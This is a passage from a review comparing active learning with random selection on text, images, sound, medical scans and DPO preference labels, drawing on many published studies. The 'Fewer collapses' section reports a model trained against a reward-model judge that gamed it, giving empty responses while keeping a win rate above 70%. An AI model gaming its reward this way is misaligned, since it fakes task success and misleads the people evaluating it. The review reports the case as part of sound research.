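In *ActiveGLAE*, Rauch, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison on ten classification datasets, with five runs per setting. They fine-tuned BERT, a smaller version of it (DistilBERT), and RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design as BERT but more pretraining. Each run started with 100 randomly chosen labelled examples and added 100 per round, up to a total of 500 or 1,600. They used no validation set for tuning, because a real project would have to pay for those labels too, and instead trained for a fixed 5 or 15 epochs (passes through the labelled examples).

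With RoBERTa and a budget of 500 labels, training for 15 epochs instead of 5 raised random selection's average over the learning curve from 64.11 to 72.36. Compared with that stronger baseline, entropy scored 0.19 points higher and BADGE, the best selection method, scored 2.14 points higher, about a quarter of the gain from longer training.

The next table gives the same average for random selection after 15 epochs, and how much each method changed it. CAL (contrastive active learning) selects examples whose predictions differ most from those of their nearest neighbours.

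| Model and budget | Random | Entropy | BADGE | Core-set | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 500 | 67.02 | +0.26 | +0.95 | +0.40 | −0.08 |
| BERT, 1,600 | 74.83 | +0.61 | +1.58 | +0.74 | +0.80 |
| DistilBERT, 500 | 64.27 | +0.37 | +1.31 | +0.59 | +0.09 |
| DistilBERT, 1,600 | 72.26 | +0.98 | +1.96 | +1.21 | +0.74 |
| RoBERTa, 500 | 72.36 | +0.19 | +2.14 | +0.52 | −0.19 |
| RoBERTa, 1,600 | 78.54 | −0.87 | −0.05 | −2.03 | −1.53 |

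BADGE was ahead in five of the six rows. With RoBERTa and 1,600 labels, every method was behind random selection.

Failed training runs explain part of RoBERTa's uneven results. In the last round of the 500-label experiments, entropy was 1.26 points behind random selection on average. On SST-2, a two-class set of film reviews, entropy scored 73.6% with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, while random selection scored 88.6%. Those figures suggest that two of the five entropy runs did no better than chance. Without SST-2, entropy would have been about 0.3 points ahead on average, so a couple of failed runs can decide which method looks better. Random selection had failures too. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 47.9% with a standard deviation of 17 points.

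Jukić and Šnajder (2022), in *Smooth Sailing*, found a way of training that made active learning's gains over random selection reliable. They fine-tuned BERT on five classification tasks with up to 1,000 or 2,000 labels and compared five selection methods with random selection, giving 25 comparisons for each way of training. In some experiments, they first continued BERT's pretraining on the task's unlabelled text. They also devised a rule for stopping training early that uses the smoothness of the features in each layer and needs no validation set.

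| Training | Significant gains over random, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 5 epochs | 6 |
| 15 epochs | 5 |
| 15 epochs, early stopping | 10 |
| Extra pretraining, 15 epochs | 22 |
| Extra pretraining, 15 epochs, early stopping | 25 |

With 5 epochs, the 25 differences ranged from −4.0 to +4.3 points and averaged 0.1. With extra pretraining and early stopping, they ranged from +0.5 to +1.7 and averaged 1.1, so the largest gains shrank but the losses disappeared. The same changes raised random selection's score on question classification from 70.6 to 92.5, far more than any selection method added.

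This differs from Chan and colleagues' finding on images, where most of the benefit of selection disappeared once the model also trained on the unlabelled pool. One possible reason is that BERT's training was so unstable at first that it gave selection methods little reliable information.

### Small leads and large label savings

Rauch and colleagues' results differ widely between datasets, which their averages don't show. Their results for BERT after 15 epochs can also be used to estimate roughly how many labels active learning saves, because they include random selection with both 500 and 1,600 labels. Scores are accuracy in percent. For the first two datasets, which have rare classes, they are the average of the accuracies on each class.

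| Dataset | Random, 500 | BADGE, 500 | Random, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 78.2 | 84.3 | 83.8 |
| FNC-1 (does an article support its headline?) | 55.2 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| AG's News (4 topics) | 89.0 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| DBPedia (14 types of article) | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 86.5 | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| TREC-6 (6 types of question) | 94.5 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
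| Banking77 (77 customer requests) | 63.4 | 65.3 | 85.8 |
| Yelp-5 (star ratings) | 53.8 | 53.1 | 56.0 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 74.2 | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| MNLI (does a sentence follow?) | 53.5 | 51.0 | 60.4 |

On the first five datasets, 500 labels chosen with BADGE did at least as well as 1,600 chosen at random, which is more than three times as many. BADGE's lead over random selection in points was large only on the two datasets with rare classes. About 10% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, and more than 70% of the FNC-1 articles belong to one class. On AG's News the lead was less than one point, but going from 500 to 1,600 random labels also added less than one point. The SST-2 result is the least certain of the five, because BADGE's lead there is about as large as the variation between runs.

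Banking77 is the reverse case. BADGE led random selection by 1.9 points, but this was equivalent to at most about 100 extra labels, since random selection gained 22 points from the next 1,100. BADGE did worse than random selection on the last three datasets, where BERT still misclassified 21% to 44% of examples after training on 1,600 randomly selected ones. Mussmann and Liang's formula predicts little saving in labels on tasks this hard. FNC-1 was also hard, but active learning could help there by finding examples of its rare classes.

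*ALPET* (2025) also reports that results depend on the task. It compared selection methods on the task of detecting which Wikipedia sentences need a citation, in languages with little labelled data. The gains over random selection were often marginal and varied with the language and the number of labels.

### A thousand trials

Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, asked what practitioners should expect if they pick an active learning method without trying it first. They combined five datasets, seven classifiers, two batch sizes and five ways of choosing examples, including random selection. They ran each of the 350 combinations three times, for a total of 1,050 trials. Six of the classifiers paired an SVM or a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) with one of three kinds of frozen text features, and the seventh was a fine-tuned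 RoBERTa. Each trial used up to 5,000 labels.

They measured the relative gain over random selection,

$$\delta=100\times\frac{F_{\text{method}}-F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{random}}}$$

where $F$ is the F1 score averaged over the classes. If random selection scores 0.80 and a method scores 0.82, then $\delta=2.5$.

Active learning did worse than random selection in 51.82% of the measurements. When it did at least as well, it gained 0.89% on average. Across all measurements it lost 0.74% on average, which implies an average loss of about 2.3% when it did worse. Gains became more common as labels accumulated, but by 5,000 labels every method performed almost the same as random selection. Using active learning throughout a project is therefore riskiest at small budgets, when labels are most valuable.

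Margin sampling was the best of the four methods and did worse than random selection 38% of the time. Discriminative active learning, which trains a second classifier to find the examples least like the labelled ones, was the worst method and did worse than random selection 70% of the time. The choice of classifier mattered even more. With RoBERTa, active learning did worse than random selection only 8% of the time and gained 1.0% on average. With an SVM on features from MPNet, a pretrained sentence model, it did worse 64% of the time and lost 1.5%.

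Ghose and Nguyen also fitted a model to predict $\delta$ from the settings of each trial. In that model, the combination of classifier and features had an importance score of 0.63, compared with 0.42 for the selection method. Features that performed better elsewhere did not bring larger gains. MPNet ranks well above the older Universal Sentence Encoder on a standard benchmark for text features, but selection did better with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

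These losses conflict with Hu and Mussmann's gains on frozen text features. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Hu and Mussmann's text tasks each had a rare class, whereas at least three of Ghose and Nguyen's five datasets have classes of nearly equal size. Ghose and Nguyen also tuned and calibrated their SVMs and random forests on a fifth of the labelled examples. Under uncertainty sampling, that fifth is mostly unusually hard examples, which may have led to poor settings.

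### Choosing with frozen features, then fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model after every batch of labels keeps annotators waiting. *Towards Efficient Active Learning in NLP via Pretrained Representations* (Vysogorets and Gopal, 2024) proposes a faster procedure, PRepAL, which chooses examples with logistic regression on frozen features and fine-tunes the language model only once, after all the labels are collected. On QNLI, retraining over 39 rounds took 5 seconds instead of 22 hours.

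The table compares PRepAL with the slower procedure, both using entropy. Each figure is the percentage accuracy of a BERT model fine-tuned on 2,000 labels, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Random | Chosen with frozen features | Chosen with fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| QNLI | 78.8 | 79.0 | 79.6 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 78.6 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
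| AG's News | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 89.6 | 89.9 | 90.7 |

PRepAL's average lead over random selection was 0.6 points, half the 1.2 points gained from fine-tuning in every round. On SST-2, QNLI and IMDb, its lead was no larger than the usual variation between runs. When Core-set used frozen features, it was 0.2 to 3.0 points worse than random selection on all five datasets.

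Vysogorets and Gopal also tested whether examples chosen using one model would help another. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on examples that entropy had chosen with BERT's features, beat random selection by 0.3 points on SST-2, 0.5 on IMDb and 0.9 on CoLA, nearly as much as when the examples were chosen with RoBERTa's own features. This is more encouraging than Lowell and colleagues' classification results, but BERT and RoBERTa are similar models, so it is weak evidence about a successor with a different design or one a thousand times larger. The selection method also matters, since examples that BatchBALD chose with BERT's features gave RoBERTa no advantage on any of the three tasks.

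### Text generation

Active learning has a weaker record on text generation than on classification. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) reports that Perlitz and colleagues (2023) found no advantage over random selection on generation tasks with 100 to 500 labelled examples. *ATGen* (2025), which presents software for active learning on generation tasks, reports that in earlier work least confidence, entropy and core-set substantially beat random selection in classification, but brought no improvement in generation and sometimes made results worse.

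One likely reason that active learning gains little over random selection in text generation is that the same input can have many correct outputs. A model may split its probability between two good summaries even when it can already do the task, so this uncertainty may be a poorer guide to which examples to label than a classifier's uncertainty between two labels. Selection also takes more computation for text generation, because some methods require the model to generate a text for every example they score.

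### What simulated experiments leave out

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed people who work on language technology. Respondents expected data labelling to remain important and active learning to stay relevant. The main obstacles to using active learning were the same as in a survey more than 15 years earlier: complicated setup, uncertain savings and a lack of tools.

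Simulations can't fully settle whether active learning saves work, because they differ from real projects in ways that Margatina and Aletras describe. Researchers often use the hidden labels to build a starting set with the right share of each class, but a real project doesn't know those shares. Simulations also assume that every example takes the same effort to label, although examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If chosen examples take 30% longer to label than random ones, and random selection needs 1.3 times as many labels, active learning saves no labeling time.

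Simulations also use different pools from real projects. People who publish a dataset often remove examples on which annotators disagreed, which leaves a more uniform pool. A model learns roughly the same things from almost any sample of such a pool, so a simulation may understate the value of selection. It may also understate that value when a published dataset still contains garbled or wrongly labelled examples. Uncertainty sampling tends to pick these, and the simulation trains on them, whereas annotators in a real project could throw them out. However, most simulations draw the pool and the test set from the same period, while real data change over time. This could make selection look better than it would be in use.

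Studies usually tune their models less than a practitioner could. A modest study with five methods, ten rounds, five runs and five datasets has to train 1,250 models, so researchers usually keep the same settings for all of them. A practitioner trains only one model per round and can tune it, and Rauch and colleagues' results suggest that tuning could change which method performs best. But many studies also have an unrealistic advantage, because they choose their final model with labels that they don't count in the budget. In Rauch and colleagues' review of 18 earlier studies, most used a validation set, and several took it from labelled data outside the budget.

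Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations understate the benefit of active learning more often than they overstate it. Testing this would require people to label both a selected set and a random set from the same raw pool, and to record how long each set took.

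## Comparisons with random selection on images and sound

Active learning has a better record on images and sound than on text. With a small classifier on frozen features and a budget of a few hundred labels, it often clearly beats random selection, especially when some classes are rare. The choice of method still matters a lot, and a method that does very well on one dataset can do much worse than random selection on another.

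### Birds, whales and 500 labels

Ecologists leave recorders running in forests and oceans and collect far more sound than they can label. McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues (2026), in *BioDCASE*, report the results of a challenge to find the best way to choose which clips to label. Seven teams submitted ten selection methods, and the organisers compared them with random selection, margin sampling, core-set and TypiClust.

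Every method used the same features from PerchV2, a pretrained model for animal sounds that turns each five-second clip into a vector of 1,536 numbers. PerchV2 stayed frozen, so only a small two-layer classifier was trained on the labels. The labeling budget was 500 clips per dataset, and the results are averages over five runs.

Three of the four datasets contain birdsong from Hawaii, Pennsylvania and the Sierra Nevada in California. The fourth contains the calls of blue and fin whales around Antarctica. A clip can contain several species or none, so the classifier makes a separate prediction for each class (a species or type of call). The score for each class is its average precision, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every clip containing that class above every clip without it. The organisers averaged these scores over the classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one, and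 then over the learning curve.

| Method | Average | Sierra Nevada | Hawaii | Pennsylvania | Whales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADU-MMR (winner) | 0.507 | 0.625 | 0.421 | 0.480 | 0.502 |
| CARE-DPP (second) | 0.505 | 0.601 | 0.428 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| Core-set | 0.464 | 0.531 | 0.394 | 0.453 | 0.477 |
| TypiClust | 0.421 | 0.430 | 0.358 | 0.421 | 0.477 |
| Margin | 0.408 | 0.438 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.457 |
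| Random | 0.401 | 0.374 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.465 |

The winning submission scored 26.4% higher than random selection on average, and eight of the ten submissions beat random selection. Margin sampling was barely ahead overall. It beat random selection only on the Sierra Nevada recordings and did worse on the other three datasets.

All ten submissions combined uncertainty with diversity. ADU-MMR starts by choosing clips that are far from every labelled clip. It adds the classifier's entropy to the score only after the average entropy over the pool has fallen below a threshold, and never gives it more than half the weight. It then fills each batch with clips that differ from one another. CARE-DPP makes a similar change at a fixed 250 labels, cutting the weight on novelty from 0.65 to 0.25. When its developers removed the step that keeps similar clips out of the same batch, the score fell from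 0.502 to 0.464, a loss of about a third of its lead over random selection.

A new project may see smaller gains than these, because the teams developed their methods on labelled data from the same four datasets, and a project at a new site would have no such labels for tuning. The 16% gain over random selection from core-set, which the organisers ran with default settings, is probably a safer guide. Some of the chosen clips would also take longer to label. Margin sampling chose clips with 31% more labels than random ones, while the winner chose clips with only 6% more.

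### Why rare classes help

The best method's gain over random selection was 67.1% on the Sierra Nevada recordings but only 8.0% on the whale recordings. Rare classes are a likely reason for the difference. The table shows the estimated number of examples of each class that 500 random clips would contain on average, based on the number of labels per clip that McEwen and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Classes | Labels per clip | Examples per class in 500 random clips | Best gain over random |
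|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada | 19 | 0.52 | 14 | 67.1% |
| Hawaii | 25 | 1.05 | 21 | 28.5% |
| Pennsylvania | 41 | 2.83 | 35 | 13.2% |
| Whales | 7 | 2.26 | 161 | 8.0% |

The gain from active learning falls steadily as random selection finds more examples of each class. If a species appears in 1% of clips, 500 random labels include about five examples of it. A method that finds the species five times as often collects about 25, which would take random selection 2,500 labels. With ten equally common classes and one class per example, 500 random labels already include about 50 examples of each class, and no method can increase every class's share of the labels at once.

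Many of the Sierra Nevada clips are also of little use. With an average of 0.52 labels per clip, at least 48% of the clips contain none of the 19 species, so such clips make up about half or more of a random selection. This could explain why margin sampling, which tends to select clips with more labels, beat random selection only on this dataset.

Four datasets are too few to prove the point, and McEwen and colleagues warn against attributing the spread to label density alone. Several of the whale calls also have most of their energy below about 60 Hz, and PerchV2 takes in only sound above that, so its features may give selection methods less useful information.

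### One class against the rest

Hu and Mussmann's experiments also had rare classes. They tried three setups: starting from 100 random labels and choosing 200 more, starting from 20 and choosing 200, and starting from 100 and choosing 100. Across their eleven datasets, that gives 33 final results for comparing random selection with least confidence.

| Type of data | Comparisons | Least confidence ahead | Average lead |
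|---|---|---|---|
| Images, pretrained features | 9 | 9 | 7.3 points |
| Text, pretrained features | 9 | 9 | 3.7 points |
| Tables, no pretraining | 15 | 11 | 0.7 points |

Random selection lost 29 of the 33 comparisons. Its four wins were all on tabular data, and the largest was 0.8 points.

Each image and text task was to distinguish one class from all the others. On CIFAR-10, only one photograph in ten belongs to the chosen class, so a classifier that never predicted that class would be right 90% of the time. Random selection scored only 88.4% after 300 labels, which suggests that the score weights the two classes equally. That weighting would further raise the scores of methods that find the rare class.

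Testing the same pretrained features with balanced classes would show how much of the larger gain on images and text came from the rare class and how much from the features.

Hu and Mussmann also propose a more elaborate method, ParBaLS. It uses a score called EPIG (expected predictive information gain), which estimates how much the label of a candidate $\hat x$ would reveal about the labels of other examples:

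$$\text{EPIG}(\hat x)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V} I\big(Y_x;Y_{\hat x}\mid\mathcal D\big)$$

Here $V$ is a set of unlabelled examples like those the classifier will be used on, $Y_x$ is the unknown label of $x$, and $\mathcal D$ is the labelled data. $I$ is mutual information, the expected reduction in the entropy of one label from learning the other.

ParBaLS builds a batch one example at a time. After each choice, it samples a guessed label from the current model and trains on it before choosing again. It does this with ten sets of guesses in parallel and averages the scores. Training on an example makes its near-duplicates score much lower, so the batch contains less repetition. When the batch is full, people label it and their labels replace the guesses.

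Across all datasets, budgets and rounds, ParBaLS was the best method or statistically tied with the best in 88% of cases, compared with 71% for least confidence and 36% for random selection. Its advantage over least confidence came mostly from tabular data, where ParBaLS did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. With pretrained features, least confidence did better in 10 of 18 comparisons. A team using pretrained features for a similar task could therefore start with least confidence, which is simpler.

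In these experiments, Core-set did worse than random selection in all 18 comparisons with pretrained features, by an average of 14 points, although it had been the best of the standard methods in the sound challenge. On the satellite images of fMoW, starting from 20 labels, it reached 57.8%, about 28 points below random selection.

One possible reason is that labelling unusual examples helps more in the sound challenge than in a yes-or-no task. In the sound challenge, a clip unlike the labelled ones may contain another species, and every species counts towards the score. In a yes-or-no task, an unusual example most likely belongs to the large "no" class, so labelling it does little to help the classifier recognise the rare "yes" class.

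### Tasks with many classes

Selection is harder when there are many classes and only a few labels for each. In *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning*, Nguyen, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared methods on CIFAR-100 and Food-101, which have about a hundred classes of equal size, and on DomainNet-Real, a varied set of object photographs. They trained a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features and repeated each experiment five times. On CIFAR-100, each round added 100 labels, so round 4 means 400 labels and round 20 means 2,000. The table gives accuracy in percent.

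| Dataset and round | Random | Least confidence | Entropy | Margin | Core-set | BADGE | CCMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, round 4 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 67.0 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, round 20 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| Food-101, round 4 | 77.0 | 63.0 | 58.6 | 75.4 | 62.8 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Food-101, round 20 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 84.5 | 90.0 | 82.8 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
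| DomainNet-Real, round 4 | 73.0 | 64.0 | 58.6 | 72.9 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet-Real, round 20 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 85.5 |

In round 4, least confidence, entropy and core-set did worse than random selection on all three datasets, by as much as 18 points. Entropy was the worst of the three on each dataset, perhaps because it depends on the probabilities of a hundred or more classes, most of them irrelevant to the image. Margin sampling, which uses only the two most probable classes, did much better.

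By round 20, margin sampling and BADGE were ahead of random selection everywhere, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. Leads this small can still save many labels. On CIFAR-100, BADGE reached 88.5% with 800 labels, while random selection reached 85.8% with 800 and 89.2% with 1,600. Interpolating linearly between those two results suggests that random selection needed about 1,400 labels to reach 88.5%, or about 1.8 times as many as BADGE.

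CCMA is Nguyen and colleagues' own method. It gets help from CLIP, a second pretrained model that learned from images with captions and can judge how well an image fits the name of a class. The method works in four steps:

1. It reduces each model's prediction for an image to a short list of plausible classes. A technique called conformal prediction sets the cut-off so that the lists have a chosen average length, three classes for CLIP and five for the classifier.
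2. It measures how much the two models disagree over the classes on either list.
3. It combines this disagreement with the classifier's own entropy, and gives the disagreement more weight when CLIP is the more confident of the two.
4. It selects a varied batch from the highest-scoring images.

CCMA beat random selection in all six rows of the table, but its final lead over BADGE was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Without its last step, CCMA's average accuracy over the learning curve on CIFAR-100 fell from 85.9% to 80.9%. CLIP stops helping once the classifier agrees with it. This happened early on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and Nguyen and colleagues found that CCMA had only a slight advantage over core-set and TypiClust there.

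### Competition from better training

Some of the strongest negative results on images come from experiments that also improved the training with methods that need no extra labels. One method, data augmentation, trains a model on altered copies of labelled images, such as cropped or mirrored ones. Another, semi-supervised learning, also trains it on the unlabelled images, for example by requiring the same prediction for two altered copies of an image.

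*Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (2019) pointed out that leading active learning methods did not consistently use either technique. When both were used, it found that recent progress in active learning was "practically negligible". In 2020, Chan and colleagues attributed much of the lost benefit to augmentation, finding that the remaining gain from active learning depended on how strong the augmentation was.

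*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) examines the same question using image classifiers that start from pretrained weights. For each dataset, it first finds the best combination of augmentation and semi-supervised learning under random selection, then tests whether adding active learning improves the results. It describes the improvements from active learning as marginal and suggests that stronger techniques may overshadow them.

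A project should therefore try these techniques before it adopts a more complicated way of choosing which examples to label. They are limited when classes are rare, because augmenting labelled bird calls can't produce a species that is missing from the labels. But CIFAR-10, the best-known test in this debate, has ten classes of equal size, so random selection quickly finds examples of all of them.

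### Finding the feature that matters

These results suggest that active learning helps less once a model has been trained well. However, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* that uncertainty sampling helped pretrained image models but not the same models without pretraining.

Their clearest example is Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds edited onto land or water backgrounds. In the pool, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, so a classifier can do well by looking only at the background. That shortcut fails on the test set, where only half the backgrounds match. Birds on the wrong background show the model which feature matters, but 100 random labels include only about five of them.

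Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned BiT, an image model pretrained on a large set of labelled photographs, and chose new examples to label by least confidence. They also ran one text experiment with RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Task | Lead over random | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Is it a land bird or a water bird? | 11 points | 5 |
| iWildCam | Which animal is in the picture, if any? | 9 points | 1.8 |
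| Treeperson | Is there a person in the picture? | 2 points | 1.6 |
| Amazon (text) | How many stars did the reviewer give? | 1 point | 1.3 |

On Waterbirds, active learning's lead over random selection was 25 points for birds on the wrong background. The model had selected these images far more often than random selection would, although they were not marked as such. In Treeperson, 90% of the training pictures with people also contain a building, and 90% of those without people contain a tree. The model again selected pictures that broke the pattern more often than random selection would.

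Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling gave no benefit or made results worse, even after Tamkin and colleagues tried a range of training settings. The amount of pretraining data also seemed to matter. On iWildCam, uncertainty sampling did not beat random selection with a BiT model pretrained on a smaller set of photographs, but it did with two models pretrained on a larger set. Those two models differed in size but did about equally well.

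Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the bird and the background easier to tell apart in the model's features. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to identify which of the four combinations of bird and background an image contained. Its accuracy was 40% with pretrained features and 31% without pretraining, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference supports their explanation, but 40% is low, so this measure probably captures only part of what pretraining contributes.

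A further experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. It used versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 95% of the backgrounds matched the type of bird, while the share of each type stayed the same. The advantage of uncertainty sampling grew as mismatched images became rarer. Rare classes have a similar effect, but here the rare images come from both classes. For example, land birds on water are rare in the pool even though land birds are common.

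This also helps explain why the result differs from Chan and colleagues' finding that pretraining reduced the accuracy gained from selection. On CIFAR-10, the pool and the test set contain the same mix of images, so a random sample of the pool represents the test set well. On Waterbirds, a random sample reproduces the pool's misleading pattern. A pretrained model can distinguish the exceptions well enough to give uncertain predictions for them, and labelling them counteracts the pattern.

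Uncertainty sampling did about the same as random selection or worse on two other datasets, Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue samples) and FMoW (land use in satellite images). Tamkin and colleagues suggest that these images are too different from the photographs used to pretrain BiT. However, Hu and Mussmann got their largest gains on satellite images. They used frozen CLIP features instead of fine-tuning BiT, and they looked for one rare class. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

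The approach also needs fairly clean labels and a pool that contains the informative exceptions. Selecting examples by uncertainty works poorly when the model cannot learn many of the unusual ones, a known problem in visual question answering.

### Medical images and crowded scenes

Hospitals often want to choose all the images to label at once, before a specialist labels any of them. *MedCAL-Bench* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested seven diversity methods for doing this, using features from 14 pretrained models. It couldn't use uncertainty sampling because no model had yet been trained on the task. The study used the features only to choose the images, then trained a separate model on the labeled images.

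Three of the benchmark's seven datasets involve classifying images, and four involve segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a lesion. Zhu and colleagues report an average for each selection method with each of three families of pretrained models, which gives 21 results per dataset. Fewer than half of the 147 results beat random selection, and the share varied widely between datasets. The methods beat random selection in 17 of 21 cases on breast ultrasound and 16 of 21 on heart scans, but in only 4 of 21 on skin images and 6 of 21 on thyroid ultrasound. The benchmark scored classification by accuracy, which rises little when a model gets better at finding a rare condition.

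The choice of pretrained model could determine whether a method did better or worse than random selection. On spleen scans, random selection scored 61.6, while core-set scored 68.3 with features from the SAM family of models and 47.9 with features from the DINO family. (The score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, and 100 is a perfect match.) Models pretrained on medical images were not consistently better than general ones. Nearly every method could beat random selection with the right features, but a hospital would need labelled images to find out which features to use.

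One method, BAL, scored only 34.6 on the spleen scans with DINO features. It tends to select images near the boundary between two clusters. Many of these were unusual slices that showed little or none of the spleen, so they were of little use for learning to outline it.

Xie, Tomizuka and Zhan (2021), in *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning*, had reported a similar problem in object detection, where a model must find every object in a picture. When they applied core-set to frozen features, with one vector for each image, the detector did worse than one trained on randomly chosen images, especially when the budget was small. They suggest that a single vector can't represent all the small objects in a crowded street, and that crowded scenes tend to have similar contents. Core-set therefore selects simple pictures of one distinctive object, which lie far from the other images but are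 less useful for training a detector.

Their solution was to describe each image by several vectors, one for each group of similar regions, and to choose images whose regions differed from those already selected. This approach beat most earlier active learning methods and chose 8,000 images in under three minutes, compared with about 42 hours for methods that retrain a model after each batch.

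## Comparisons with random selection on preference labels

Choosing which preference labels to collect gave mixed results even before anyone tried it on pretrained language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano et al. (2017) trained agents from scratch to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They trained several reward models on judgements of which of two short clips showed better behaviour, then requested labels for the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This helped on some tasks and did worse than random selection on others. Those reward models started from different random weights. Reward models fine-tuned from a single language model share most of their starting weights, so they are likely to disagree less. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this case.

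Results for language models conflict. One controlled study found no consistent advantage over random selection, while several others report clear gains.

### Online DPO with and without selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, which Oh, Lee and colleagues published in April 2026, compares selection with random choice in online DPO. Each model first trained for one pass on good responses from the dataset. That version became both the starting point and the frozen reference copy. Training then repeated four steps:

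1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Either the selection rule or a random draw picks pairs of responses.
3. An AI judge labels the better response in each pair.
4. The model trains on these labels with the DPO loss.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-stage rule for choosing which response pairs to label. The first stage keeps the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, estimated from the average log probability of responses it generated. The second stage takes the response pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

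Oh and colleagues tested Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each. The weakest judge was DeBERTa, a small reward model, and the strongest were three sizes of GPT-5. They also used Skywork, a stronger reward model than DeBERTa, and Beaver, a reward model for safety.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks shows whether training damaged the model's general abilities. The table shows selected results, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

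| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 ± 0.24 | +1.18 ± 0.15 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
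| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.56 ± 0.68 | −0.58 ± 0.45 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 92.9% | 81.6% | +1.29 ± 0.82 | +1.39 ± 0.84 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit over random selection, but their full win-rate results favor random selection. It had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with GPT-5 judges, where it led by an average of 7.6 points.

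Selection also increased the computation time for one cycle of choosing pairs and training on them from 9 seconds to 181, a factor of 20.2. Whether the extra time matters depends on how much a label costs.

### Fewer collapses

The best case for active selection is Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge. Under random selection, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15.90. These figures suggest that one run lost nearly 30 points while the other two hardly changed. No run with active selection had such a large drop.

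Collapse here means that the model learned to score well with the judge without doing the task. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps. By step 500, the model gave an empty response to all 16 sampled prompts, but its win rate was still above 70%.

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce the variation between runs in such fragile settings, even though it doesn't reliably raise win rates. The evidence for reduced variation is thin. Judging by the averages and standard deviations, about six of the 81 random runs collapsed, compared with about three of the 81 selected runs, and chance could easily produce that difference. All three collapses on harmlessness happened under random selection, but on instruction following each method had three. In one instruction-following setting, Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa, only selected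 runs collapsed.

The collapses also make it hard to see how selection performed when training went normally. In 20 of the 27 combinations, neither method shows signs of a collapsed run. Random selection had the higher win rate in 16 of these 20 and led by an average of 5.7 points across all 20. The two methods' benchmark changes differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Pairs the model is already sure about

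Only the first stage of the rule selects for uncertainty, although Oh and colleagues describe the whole rule as uncertainty-based. The second stage picks the pairs that the model ranks most confidently. The four invented pairs below show how much this choice matters. Each has an estimated difference in reward between its two responses and a range that probably contains the true difference.

| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Range | Predicted chance that the first response wins |
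|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | ±0.5 | 95% |
| Q | 1.5 | ±1.2 | 82% |
| R | 0.2 | ±0.8 | 55% |
| S | 0.05 | ±0.1 | 51% |

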